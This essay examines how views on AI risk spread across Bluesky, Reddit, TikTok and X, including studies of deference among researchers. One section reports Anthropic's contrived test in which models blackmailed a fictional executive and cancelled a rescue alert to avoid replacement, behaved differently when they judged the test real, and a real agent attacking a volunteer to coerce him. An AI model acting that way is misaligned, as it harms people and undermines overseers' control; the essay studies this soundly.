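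Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, used starter packs to find six AI-related groups. These were 2,398 artists who reject AI, 1,826 people in AI research, 1,322 people from packs with no particular stance, 588 anti-AI activists, 349 pro-AI activists and 277 artists who use AI. The groups had few members in common. Only 8.9% of the pro-AI activists and 3.9% of the anti-AI activists also appeared in the research group.

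Huynh and colleagues then looked at how each group reacted to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that rivalled the best American ones at a fraction of their disclosed training cost. It came out on 20 January 2025 and became front-page news a week later, when technology shares crashed. They estimated how strongly each group responded to the news itself and how much further the discussion spread between members.

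Pro-AI activists and their opponents responded almost equally to the news, posting about DeepSeek at roughly 110 times their usual rate when nobody they followed was already discussing it. The discussion then spread more among the pro-AI activists. The researchers measured spread within each group using a number similar to a disease's reproduction number, where a value above 1 means that a conversation tends to grow. It peaked at 1.806 among the pro-AI activists and 1.084 among their opponents. The pro-AI discussion also peaked later, about three days after the news broke, compared with a day and a half among opponents.

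These are single estimates without margins of error, from groups that favour prominent accounts, so the gap between 1.806 and 1.084 may be partly noise. The study also counted any post containing the word "DeepSeek", including jokes and complaints, so it measured attention rather than opinion. Its most relevant finding for AI timelines may be that only 1.2% of the artists who reject AI mentioned DeepSeek, compared with 10.7% of the research group. If evidence of rapid progress rarely comes up in a circle, its members have less reason to revise their timelines, though they could have read about DeepSeek in a newspaper.

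### The dataset and the blocklists

On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, published a collection of one million public Bluesky posts for machine-learning research. 404 Media reported that hundreds of people replied angrily that he had taken their posts without permission. He removed the collection and apologized the next day, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024).

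In *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)*, Eugene Yan, who writes about machine learning, described what followed. Some of the replies were death threats. Users added many of van Strien's colleagues to blocklists, which are shared lists that let subscribers block or mute every listed account at once. Other developers responded by publishing even larger collections, including one with 20 million posts. Yan made his own list of accounts he considered abusive and anti-AI. A large account on that list shared it with about 20,000 followers, and strangers began leaving anti-AI comments under his unrelated posts.

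Yan read the critics' profiles and found a dozen or more artists, writers and musicians who didn't want AI companies to train on their work, and a second group who posted adult material. Together these made up only 10 to 20% of the critics he looked at, and most of the others seemed to be ordinary users. Their complaints were about consent and theft. None of the replies he quotes mentions catastrophic risk.

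Blocklists can divide a debate more thoroughly than a ranking formula can. Someone who subscribes to a list of Hugging Face employees stops seeing all of them, including any who share her worries about AI, because the list selects people by employer, not opinion. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, a sceptic stops listening to people whose beliefs have drifted too far from hers, whereas a blocklist subscriber stops hearing from people before she has found out what they believe.

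It is unclear how many people use blocklists in this way. By 30 March 2026, about 125,000 users had blocked Attie, an AI tool launched by Bluesky, according to The Lowdown Blog's *Bluesky's New AI Tool Is Already Its 2nd Most Blocked Account* (2026). Only J. D. Vance, the US vice president, had more blocks. Attie's blockers made up about 0.3% of Bluesky's roughly 43 million accounts, but many of those accounts are dormant. The blockers would amount to about a sixteenth of the roughly two million daily users that Brooks and Dupuis reported in late 2025.

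### Do AI researchers stay on X to avoid hostility?

Reece (2025) wrote in September that AI researchers were all still on X and wouldn't move to places where people would only criticize them. Gruber (2026) quotes the technology writer Mike Masnick, who said several people had told him they liked the idea of Bluesky but had gone back to X because any mention of using AI at work drew ridicule. Gruber agreed, after his own posts about AI met a hostile response on Bluesky. Yan also quotes AI practitioners who said the dataset affair had put them off.

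There is no reason to doubt these people when they say that hostility drove them away, but it may not explain why the field as a whole is on X. Computer scientists and engineers joined Bluesky at a lower rate than most scholars, but physicists and doctors joined at an even lower rate, and hostility over AI is an unlikely reason for that. Around half of the academics who moved did so before February 2024, many months before the dataset affair. A more mundane explanation is that the people who build AI were already on Twitter and stay because the others do.

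"All" is certainly wrong, since Huynh and colleagues found more than 1,800 people in Bluesky's AI research packs. Yan himself decided to keep using both sites. Bluesky also isn't unusually nasty in general. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found that only a small fraction of posts were seriously toxic, and that the fraction didn't change noticeably after the site opened to the public. The trouble seems concentrated in certain subjects, and AI may be one of them.

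If hostility does keep people away, it probably affects some kinds of AI worker more than others. Masnick's acquaintances were enthusiastic users of AI tools. People who dislike AI companies might be more welcoming to a safety researcher with a high P(doom), though many of them consider talk of extinction to be marketing.

### Camps on a single platform

People can split into camps over AI without changing platform, as they have on Reddit. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, written between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026. Four of the communities were large ones for general AI discussion, such as r/ChatGPT. The other 21 existed to oppose AI, defend it or argue about it. The researchers used a language model to label posts as toxic if they were rude or disrespectful enough to make people likely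 to leave the discussion. They had checked the model against human judgements of 766 posts.

In the communities devoted to the conflict, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. The gap remained when the researchers gave every community equal weight (26.3% against 4.4%), so one or two very toxic forums don't explain it. Both sides posted toxic content.

| Type of community | Toxic posts | Most common target of toxic posts |
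|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 35.6% | Opponents of AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 29.1% | Supporters of AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| General | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

The differences among the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance, since individual communities varied widely. But angry people in general communities were mostly angry at AI, while those in the communities built around the conflict were mostly angry at each other. This looks like affective polarization, which can occur even when people agree about how dangerous AI is.

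Joining such a community might make a person more hostile, or hostile people might be more likely to join. The history of these communities slightly favors the second explanation. They grew from 124 usable posts in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026, yet their monthly toxicity rate has stayed between about 27% and 35% since 2024. When OpenAI released a popular image generator in March 2025, the number of posts more than doubled and the toxicity rate barely changed. Newcomers were apparently about as hostile as the regulars from the start, rather than becoming hostile gradually. But they could also have adopted the community's tone within days, and Zhang and colleagues didn't follow individual users to find out.

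Very little of this fighting seems to concern catastrophe. Judging by their names, most of the anti-AI communities are about art, "slop" and the people who defend it. Only r/AIDangers is named for AI's dangers, and it supplied about 2% of the posts that the researchers labelled in the 21 communities. People who expect AI to kill everyone may argue just as bitterly elsewhere, but these figures don't measure how they behave.

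### A study that would separate sorting from persuasion

There is fairly good evidence that people sorted themselves across platforms by field, politics and social circle. There is less evidence that they sorted by opinion about AI, because nobody recorded what the movers thought of AI before they moved. There is no direct evidence that the platforms persuaded people to change their views. The studies of AI talk described above all looked at posts, and none asked the same people for their P(doom) before and after they changed platforms.

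Political scientists Serlin and Yorgason (2026) did something close to this in *Buying Followers*, using Pew Research Center surveys that questioned the same Americans repeatedly from 2020 to 2024. They divided 8,362 people by whether they had used Twitter daily in 2021, before Musk bought it, and compared how the two groups' answers to 145 political questions changed after the purchase. Because they grouped people by their 2021 use, daily users who later left Twitter in disgust stayed in the same group, so their departure couldn't make that group's views falsely appear to shift.

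Daily Twitter users moved to the right by 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations relative to everyone else, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Liberals were also much more likely than conservatives to leave the site. So persuasion and sorting happened together, and anyone who had only compared the people on Twitter before and after the purchase would have mistaken much of the sorting for persuasion. This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide, since daily users might have reacted differently to the events of those years for other reasons, but they hadn't been drifting to the right before the purchase.

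A panel on AI could copy this design. The monthly survey that could test how much algorithms matter, which asks about P(doom), timelines and a pause, would also work here if it recorded which platforms people use and how they feel about those who disagree. Some X users would join Bluesky during the study. If their answers already differed from those of other X users before they joined, that would be sorting. If the two groups started out alike and diverged after the move, the new platform would be a plausible cause, although whatever prompted the move could also have changed the movers' minds.

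To rule that out, the researchers could pay a random half of the panel to spend most of their social media time on Bluesky for six months. Not everyone would comply, so the study would need a larger sample. Detecting a 3-point change in worry would take 1,600 people per group if everyone complied, but about 4,400 if only 60% did (1,600 / 0.6²).

Such a survey is feasible for the public, but there may not be enough AI safety researchers in the world to do the same with them. The best chance to study them would be another event like Brazil's ban, which pushed people onto a new platform whatever they thought of AI. The survey would have to be running already to record what people believed before they moved.

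## Which claims about AI reach a wide audience?

Most people come across AI in short videos, headlines and jokes, and don't follow the arguments between AI researchers and their critics. One view is that platforms favour alarming claims, so the public hears mainly about danger. Another is that most of what people see about AI concerns other topics, such as job applications or videos of dancing pandas.

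A platform can favour alarming claims about AI even when those claims make up a small share of total views. Suppose 1 in 100 videos about AI warns of catastrophe, and each warning gets three times as many views as any other video. The warnings would still receive only about 3% of all views (3 / (3 + 99)).

### What 25,000 videos were about

Large studies of how people talk about AI are still rare, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). One of the most relevant is Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, in which the political scientist Andy Hall and his colleagues collected about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos posted in 2026, with over 2 billion combined views. They searched for keywords linked to positive or negative feelings about AI and transcribed the results. Language models then filtered the videos by relevance and stance, checked those labels in a stricter second pass, and gave each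 video a topic from a fixed list. The researchers used hand-checked samples to set the models' confidence thresholds.

Videos that embraced AI outnumbered videos that rejected it by about 3 to 1. Hall calls the two groups adopters and resisters because many of the videos were not simply positive or negative in tone. The table gives the main topics in each group, weighted by views.

| Videos embracing AI | Share | Videos rejecting AI | Share |
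|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General hatred of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

If the 3-to-1 ratio also holds for views, videos about existential risk received 8% of a quarter of them, or about 40 million views (2% of the total). Many of the most popular videos on the subject showed famous figures such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, or summarized their opinions. So experts' warnings do reach TikTok, but mostly from a few celebrities.

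The videos predate the Anthropic researcher's resignation thread of September 2026. That thread had more than twice the estimated total views of all the existential-risk videos in the sample, although scrolling past a post takes less attention than watching a video. A repeat of the study might well find a larger share for existential risk.

One reader of Free Systems objected that watching a video doesn't mean endorsing it. A video with 2 million views may have a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop", and the algorithm shows people AI videos whether they want them or not. The objection is sound because the study measured exposure. The large number of cheerful videos may only show that they are easy to make.

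Another reader doubted that joke videos made with AI belong in the count, since a video of a dancing panda, for example, doesn't express an opinion about AI. Excluding memes and effects lowers the ratio from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, and excluding creative tools as well lowers it to about 1.3 to 1. This badly weakens any claim that TikTok and YouTube are friendly to AI. It weakens the finding about existential risk much less, because that topic would still get only about 3.5% of the remaining views.

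Neither figure shows whether the platforms favour warnings, because Hall reports each topic's share of views but not its share of videos. If existential risk made up 3% of the resisting videos but 8% of their views, for example, warnings would be drawing more views per video than other complaints. A different list of keywords could also have found a different mix of videos.

Two other projects suggest that danger is not the main theme of popular videos. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), which covers only language models in health, found that mentions of risks to individuals rose slightly overall but became less frequent on TikTok, where the data end in August 2024. Tina Law, a sociologist at UC Davis, is building a database of more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI from 2019 to 2025. Her preliminary analysis found lessons on machine learning, advice on starting a business with AI, and explainers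 from companies that sell AI, such as Google.

### Why some claims travel further

How far a claim spreads depends on engagement ranking and on people's decisions to share it. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied these decisions in *The spread of true and false news online* by tracing rumours that spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017 and that six fact-checking organizations had investigated. The data covered about 126,000 cascades, each made up of an original tweet and all its retweets.

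True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of retweet cascades of false claims reached between 1,000 and 100,000. People were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, even after the researchers adjusted for the original poster's follower count, activity and account age. Bots sped up true and false claims equally, so the difference seems to come from human choices.

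Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that novelty was the reason. They compared the rumours with tweets that users had seen in the previous 60 days, and the false rumours differed more from those tweets than the true ones did. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers don't claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets.

They had also reported that false news spread in longer chains and broader patterns than true news. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the same data but compared only cascades of equal size. Almost all the differences in shape disappeared. If a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell which was which from the pattern of retweets. False stories still reached more people, because each person who saw one was more likely to share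 it.

A small difference in infectiousness can greatly change a claim's reach. Suppose each person who shares a careful claim prompts an average of 0.5 others to share it. The expected number of sharers is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If a more exciting claim is 70% more infectious, each sharer prompts 0.85 others, and the expected total is 1 / (1 − 0.85), or about 6.7, more than three times as many.

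However, the number of times an article is shared doesn't show how many people believe it. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* estimated how many Twitter users would both see an article and believe it. In the first hours after publication, true articles gained far more exposure than false ones among people likely to believe them. The study covered only a limited number of top-trending articles, so it doesn't overturn the finding about rumours, but it suggests that retweet counts exaggerate the influence of false news.

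None of these studies singled out claims about AI, and many such claims would not fit their categories. For example, fact-checkers can't rate "AI will probably kill everyone" as true or false. Novelty may apply better to claims about AI, but it doesn't always favour alarming ones. A report that AI has cured a disease is as surprising as a report that AI has threatened someone, and warnings of extinction become less surprising with repetition.

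The exaggerated headline "AI blackmails engineer" is more novel than "AI blackmails invented executive in a test designed to provoke it", so Vosoughi and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect it to spread further. Juul and Ugander's result implies that a platform could not tell from how the two versions spread which one was exaggerated. In Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander adds that restraining large accounts or flagging long chains would slow true and false news equally. These measures would therefore slow accurate warnings about AI as well as inaccurate ones.

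### How a blackmail test lost its conditions

The blackmail story comes from a real safety test, which Anthropic described when it released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and explained fully a month later in *Agentic misalignment*. The model played Alex, an agent that monitored a fictional company's emails and had instructions to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that a model with different goals would replace it that day, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible for the replacement, was having an affair.

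The researchers deliberately ruled out the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that nobody above him could be reached in time, and that anyone who took his job would make the same decision. The researchers also repeatedly rewrote the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model attempted it. With the threat alone, Claude attempted blackmail in 86% of runs and GPT-4.1 in about 0%. Anthropic warned that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have made the models more likely to use all the information they were given.

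Many of these details soon disappeared. Nolan (2025) explained the fictional setting and the forced choice in the Fortune article *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, but the headline mentioned neither. Later that week Fortune ran *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (Urbain, 2025), a story from the news agency AFP. The full headline mentioned stress tests, but the photo caption read as if Claude had blackmailed a real engineer.

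The story circulated again in February 2026 as a short video. NDTV (2026) reported that in the clip, Anthropic's UK policy chief, Daisy McGregor, told a conference that Claude could resort to blackmail, and answered "yes" when asked whether it had been ready to kill someone. A popular X account posted the clip with the comment that Claude was "willing to blackmail and kill" to avoid being shut down. According to Green's blog post *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral*, another copy, shared by the campaign group ControlAI, had 3.7 million views.

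In May 2026 Anthropic traced Claude's blackmail behaviour to stories about evil AI in its training data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). GB News headlined its version *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* (Siddell, 2026), although the "human user" was an invented executive.

| Version | Threat to the model | Test or fictional setting | Other options closed off |
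|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report | Included | Included | Included |
| Nolan's article | Included | Included | Included |
| Nolan's headline | Included | Only the word "study" | Missing |
| Photo caption with Urbain's story | Included | Missing | Missing |
| X post with the clip | Included | Included | Missing |
| Siddell's headline | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The claim about killing changed even more. NDTV wrote that Claude had gone as far as "planning the murder of an engineer". In the test, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", an accident trapped the executive in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Claude Opus 4 cancelled the alert in 65 of 100 runs. That is disturbing, but the model didn't arrange the accident, and no real person was in danger.

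Ranking algorithms are not solely responsible for the simplified claims, because headline writers and an Anthropic executive had already left out conditions before most users saw the story. A member of Anthropic's alignment team also told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in a passage quoted by Willison, that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". Platforms may then give the version with the fewest conditions the widest reach, but nobody has compared how widely the different versions spread.

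Some of the lost details make the finding more worrying. In one variant, the researchers asked Claude to decide first whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% where it stated that it was being tested. In another variant, they directly instructed it not to use people's private affairs as leverage and added other safety rules, but the blackmail rate fell only from 96% to 37%.

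In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside tests, but Anthropic (2026) described a real case. After a volunteer rejected an AI agent's contribution to a software project, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Someone who remembers only "AI blackmails people" is wrong about the 2025 test, but may have a better sense of what AI agents can do than someone who dismissed the story because the test was artificial.

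### Paid messages on both sides

Some claims reach a wide audience because somebody pays to promote them. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means "Who is making us anxious about AI?", describes campaigns for and against regulation. The account is second-hand and hostile to both sides, so its figures are less certain than those from the studies above.

Huxiu reported that the Future of Life Institute, which advocates stricter rules on advanced AI, launched a campaign called Protect What's Human in February 2026 with a budget of up to $8 million. The first advertisements ran on television, streaming services and social media in five US states. A public relations firm also recruited teachers, builders, parents and veterans to make videos, and paid them per video regardless of how many followers they had.

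On the other side, Build American AI offered TikTok creators $5,000 a video to argue that safety rules would make America lose its lead in technology. Huxiu attributes the $5,000 figure to WIRED. The group is backed by Leading the Future, a political fund that reports over $140 million in donations and pledges. The fund's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, although OpenAI says the company itself gave nothing.

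The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said in a video in September 2026 that a lobbying group had offered her a large sum to warn that AI would destroy humanity. She said the group would not reveal who was paying and had already written the script, including the papers she should cite and the fear she should show. Hossenfelder refused, and said that people also pay for optimistic messages and that creators rarely disclose such deals. The story is plausible, but it rests on her word alone, and the group is unnamed.

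Undisclosed payments make it harder to judge public opinion from videos, and a fairly small budget could have an effect on a topic that few videos cover. At $5,000 each, $1 million buys 200 videos. If 2% of the videos in Hall's sample were about existential risk, that would be 500 videos. The platforms hold many more videos than the sample, so the real effect would be smaller than these numbers suggest, but a campaign could still make a rare opinion look noticeably more common.

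The Future of Life Institute's campaign may not persuade anyone. Removing political advertisements from people's feeds in 2020 had no detectable effect on their knowledge or on polarization. The institute also seems to have decided that extinction is not the best subject for its advertising. According to Huxiu, its two main films show farmers, carpenters, children and young parents, and the launch announcement quoted a mother whose son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The most-watched videos about AI have similarly immediate, personal subjects.

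### What prominent people and the public fear

If a few well-known experts supply many of the popular warnings, it matters whether they share their audience's worries. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 Americans with 100 "AI influencers", who were the researchers, executives, artists and officials on Time magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI.

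The researchers took the influencers' views from interviews with Time and asked the public directly, using a sample that matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Jobs were the most common theme in both groups, as the table shows. The counts are of mentions and include hopes as well as fears.

| Rank | US public | AI influencers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer jobs (144) | Fewer jobs (13) |
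| 2 | Better social services, especially medicine (74) | Loss of privacy (12) |
| 3 | Irresponsible use (66) | Irresponsible use and the need for regulation (11) |
| 4 | Higher productivity (65) | More innovation (10) |
| 5 | Misinformation (55) | Global conflict (8) |

Moreira and colleagues describe the contrast differently. They say ordinary Americans worry about losing control of AI, whereas influencers talk about regulating it, "seemingly to deflect attention" from their interest in making money. The data don't establish that motive. Time's journalists also chose what to ask in the interviews, so influencers may have fears they didn't mention.

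Loss of control is not among the public's five main themes either. It became prominent later in the study, when participants repeatedly chose which of two goals they would want society to have spent money on. The researchers had drawn the 40 goals from the influencers' hopes and fears. Keeping AI under human oversight ranked third, preventing AI from destroying humanity ranked sixth, and preventing its use to create new pathogens ranked 34th.

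People may therefore seldom bring up extinction themselves but still rank it highly when prompted. Asking people "What worries you about AI?" could give a very different impression of public opinion than asking them "Should we prevent AI from destroying humanity?"

Reading influencers' views may also have moved human control up the list. Participants first wrote down their own fears, then had to read the views of at least five influencers, and then ranked the goals. Moreira and colleagues didn't have a comparison group that ranked the goals without reading anything, so they can't tell whether participants already had this concern or had just picked it up.

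The public's fears also differ from the complaints in popular videos. Jobs were by far the most common theme among the 330 Americans, but theft of creative work drew the most views among the videos that Hall classed as resisting AI. Artists' cause may do so well on TikTok because they have a strong grievance and know how to make videos, while office workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may never post about it.

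## Do researchers take their timelines and risk estimates from one another?

If a few well-known experts supply many of the warnings that reach the public, it matters how those experts formed their views. Suppose 50 AI researchers on X bring their timelines forward from 2035 to 2031 over a single spring. They may all have watched a new model do something they had expected to take years, or two or three of them may have changed their minds for good reasons and the rest copied them. Their posts would look much the same either way, but in the second case only two or three people would have weighed the evidence.

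Deference means adopting another person's estimate out of trust, without checking the reasons for it. It is often sensible, since nobody has time to investigate everything, but it can lead readers to mistake a feed full of copied estimates for many independent ones. The evidence on deference concerns AI directly, unlike most of the experiments on ranking, but almost none of it is experimental.

### The same ten people

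Clarke (2022) raised the problem in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI safety post. He noticed that people readily stated their timelines but seldom explained how they reached them, and he suspected that few had worked them out themselves. If so, people were treating each other's views as independent when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people", a number Clarke offered as a guess.

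Clarke expected several kinds of harm. People would be too sure of their timelines because they thought they had more evidence than they did. A whole community could come to believe it had more or less settled the question only because the same dates kept coming up. Small groups who mostly talked to each other might converge for no good reason. And people who never said whom they were deferring to would never have to ask whether they had chosen well. He thought the same might be true of P(doom).

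In a comment on the post, Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to pass some threshold, because smart people they trusted thought so. He spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right. So deference can spread a correct belief, but the people who repeated this one added little to what Hassabis already knew.

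Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, described the opposite habit, which he called anti-deference. If members of a community distrust a critic such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, hearing him say that human-level AI is far off may make them more confident that it is near. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, researchers ignore colleagues whose views are too far from their own. Anti-deference is worse, because people then move away from the conclusion that the critic's evidence supports.

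Clarke followed up by surveying 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong in October 2022. Respondents named the three people they deferred to most on timelines, in order. The most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written an influential forecast that compared the computing power needed for advanced AI with that of the human brain. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all prominent writers on AI risk, came next.

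Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views relied on similar assumptions and arguments. Respondents who named someone less famous may have been deferring indirectly to one of the leading figures.

The survey suggests that deference was common and that much of it went to a few people. It can't show how common deference was across the field, because anyone could take part and the 91 volunteers are a poor sample of the field. Clarke also didn't ask how much weight respondents gave each person, so someone who had adjusted her timeline slightly after reading Cotra counted the same as someone who had adopted Cotra's date.

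Many respondents said they relied on their own judgement, but forum users admire independent thinking, so some may have exaggerated theirs. One respondent couldn't remember whether they had claimed a view of their own, but said that if they had, it was probably a mixture of confusion, intuition and beliefs picked up from the people around them.

The survey closed before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many more people have joined the argument since. No one seems to have run a later survey asking a representative sample of AI researchers whom they defer to.

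### Counting one source five times

Double counting means treating repetitions of one piece of evidence as independent evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030. A forecaster publishes a report arguing that it will happen, and the researcher judges that such a report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by three. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, so her new odds are 0.75, and her new probability is 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%.

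Suppose she hears about the report through five accounts on X. Each gives the forecaster's conclusion without saying where it came from, so she mistakes the five posts for separate findings and triples her odds after each one.

| Times she counts the report | Odds | Probability of human-level AI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 3 | 6.75 | 87% |
| 4 | 20.25 | 95% |
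| 5 | 60.75 | 98% |

She ends up almost certain, though the evidence should have left her thinking the claim slightly less likely than not. The forecaster could make the same mistake if she sees five people post her own date and takes it as confirmation, not realizing that they got it from her.

Repetition is sometimes informative. If all five people had checked the report for errors before passing it on, their approval would be some evidence that it was sound. If each check justified multiplying the odds by 1.1, the researcher's probability should rise to about 55%, still far below 98%.

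Few people calculate like this, and most readers probably discount some of what they hear twice. To discount correctly, they need to know which posts share a source, and whether they can tell depends partly on the platform. X shows the original author's name on a repost, but not whose argument persuaded someone who posts "my median is 2030."

People can also mislead one another while reasoning sensibly. Suppose each member of a group has a private clue that is right two times in three, and they guess aloud in turn. There is a one in nine chance that the first two both have misleading clues and guess wrong. A third person with a correct clue then follows the two earlier guesses, so the next person learns nothing new from hers. Economists call this an information cascade. One commenter on Clarke's post cites a laboratory experiment in which Anderson and Holt found that such cascades develop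 consistently, including wrong ones that persisted even when later participants had better clues. A cascade arises because people share only their conclusions, whereas the Zollman effect can arise even when researchers share all their results.

Clarke proposed that people say where their numbers came from. For example, someone might write that she is adopting Cotra's timeline because Cotra seems to have thought about it most. A forecaster can also publish two figures, one based only on her own reasoning and one adjusted for what other people think. In practice, these figures are hard to separate. Commenters on the post warned that someone who hears a technical argument from a person she admires may think the argument persuaded her when she is deferring to the speaker. She also hears only the arguments that people chose to repeat.

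### Two accounts that choose what researchers read

Researchers' estimates could also move together because the researchers read the same papers. Each might judge the papers independently, but someone else would have chosen which ones she saw.

In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied two X accounts with large audiences, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, which regularly post links to new machine-learning papers. Half of those posts came within a day of a paper's release and 95% within a week. The researchers collected more than 8,000 papers that the accounts shared between December 2018 and October 2023, and looked for a similar unshared paper to compare with each.

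The researchers matched papers by year, conference or journal, number of authors, topic, whether the paper was free to read, and two measures each of how often other researchers had cited the first author and the most-cited author. Software judged the topic from the title and abstract. Papers shared by AK had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For papers shared by Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

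To test whether the two accounts pick better papers, Weissburg and colleagues compared the scores that conference reviewers had given both papers in a pair. They found no significant difference, but they had scores for only 13% of the pairs.

They also used the review scores to estimate the effect of sharing. The shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely than their matches to be in the more-cited half of the sample, and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. They assumed that quality affects both scores and citations but a post on X affects only citations, so they subtracted from each figure any advantage the shared papers had in review scores. The estimates shrank but stayed above zero.

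This correction accounts only for the qualities that reviewers reward. If AK tends to choose papers with a striking demonstration, and reviewers don't care about demonstrations, those papers might have drawn more citations even if AK hadn't chosen them. Only randomization would rule this out. Weissburg and colleagues cite randomized trials that found no significant effect of tweets on citations, but they argue that machine learning is different because its researchers are much more active on X and have far more papers to choose from.

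So two accounts, AK's and Komatsuzaki's, probably influence which papers AI researchers notice. They are also less independent as sources than they seem, because AK shared 65% of the papers that Komatsuzaki did.

Citations don't show what researchers believe, because researchers also cite papers they think are wrong, want to beat or have barely read. Weissburg and colleagues also studied machine learning in general, not work on catastrophic risk. A steady supply of impressive results might well shorten the timelines of everyone who follows AK, but researchers would have to ask those followers for their timelines to find out.

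### Anthropic's staff and everybody else

If researchers influence one another, people who work together at an AI company should have distinctive views. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions in August 2026.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
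| Think that by 2030 AI could do 80% or more of the work they do now | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their working time they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

The two groups' views of what AI can do now were much closer, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues infer that staff and the public differ in their experiences of AI's abilities, not in their theories of the labour market.

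Inside knowledge is a plausible explanation. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Someone who sees this every day has good reason to expect more from AI than someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a simple question.

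But people also choose where to work. Someone who expects AI to transform science by 2030 is more likely to apply to Anthropic than someone who thinks it is a bubble. For selection alone to turn 39% into 91%, people who expect a Nobel-level discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely to work at the company as people who don't. That is a large ratio, but engineers are probably more optimistic than the public to begin with. If 65% of them already expected such a discovery, the ratio would only need to be about five. A commenter on Clarke's post mentioned a similar pattern in philosophy. About 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards belief in God, compared with 16% of philosophers in general, and it seems unlikely that the specialists have all found an argument their colleagues missed.

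Social reinforcement would produce the same result. Employees hear confident forecasts at lunch, read them in internal chats and see them on X, where many employees follow each other. A new employee who arrived unsure could treat repetitions of one colleague's argument as separate evidence.

The survey can't show which of these explanations is right, because staff would expect faster progress under all three. The gap in time saved doesn't show this either, since staff may have better tools, may have been keener on AI from the start, or may have picked up the company's enthusiasm. But the agreement about present-day AI makes it less likely that staff simply exaggerate everything about AI.

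People outside the companies provide a comparison. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of very accurate predictions, mostly about world politics. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives the panel's forecasts of when AI will outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

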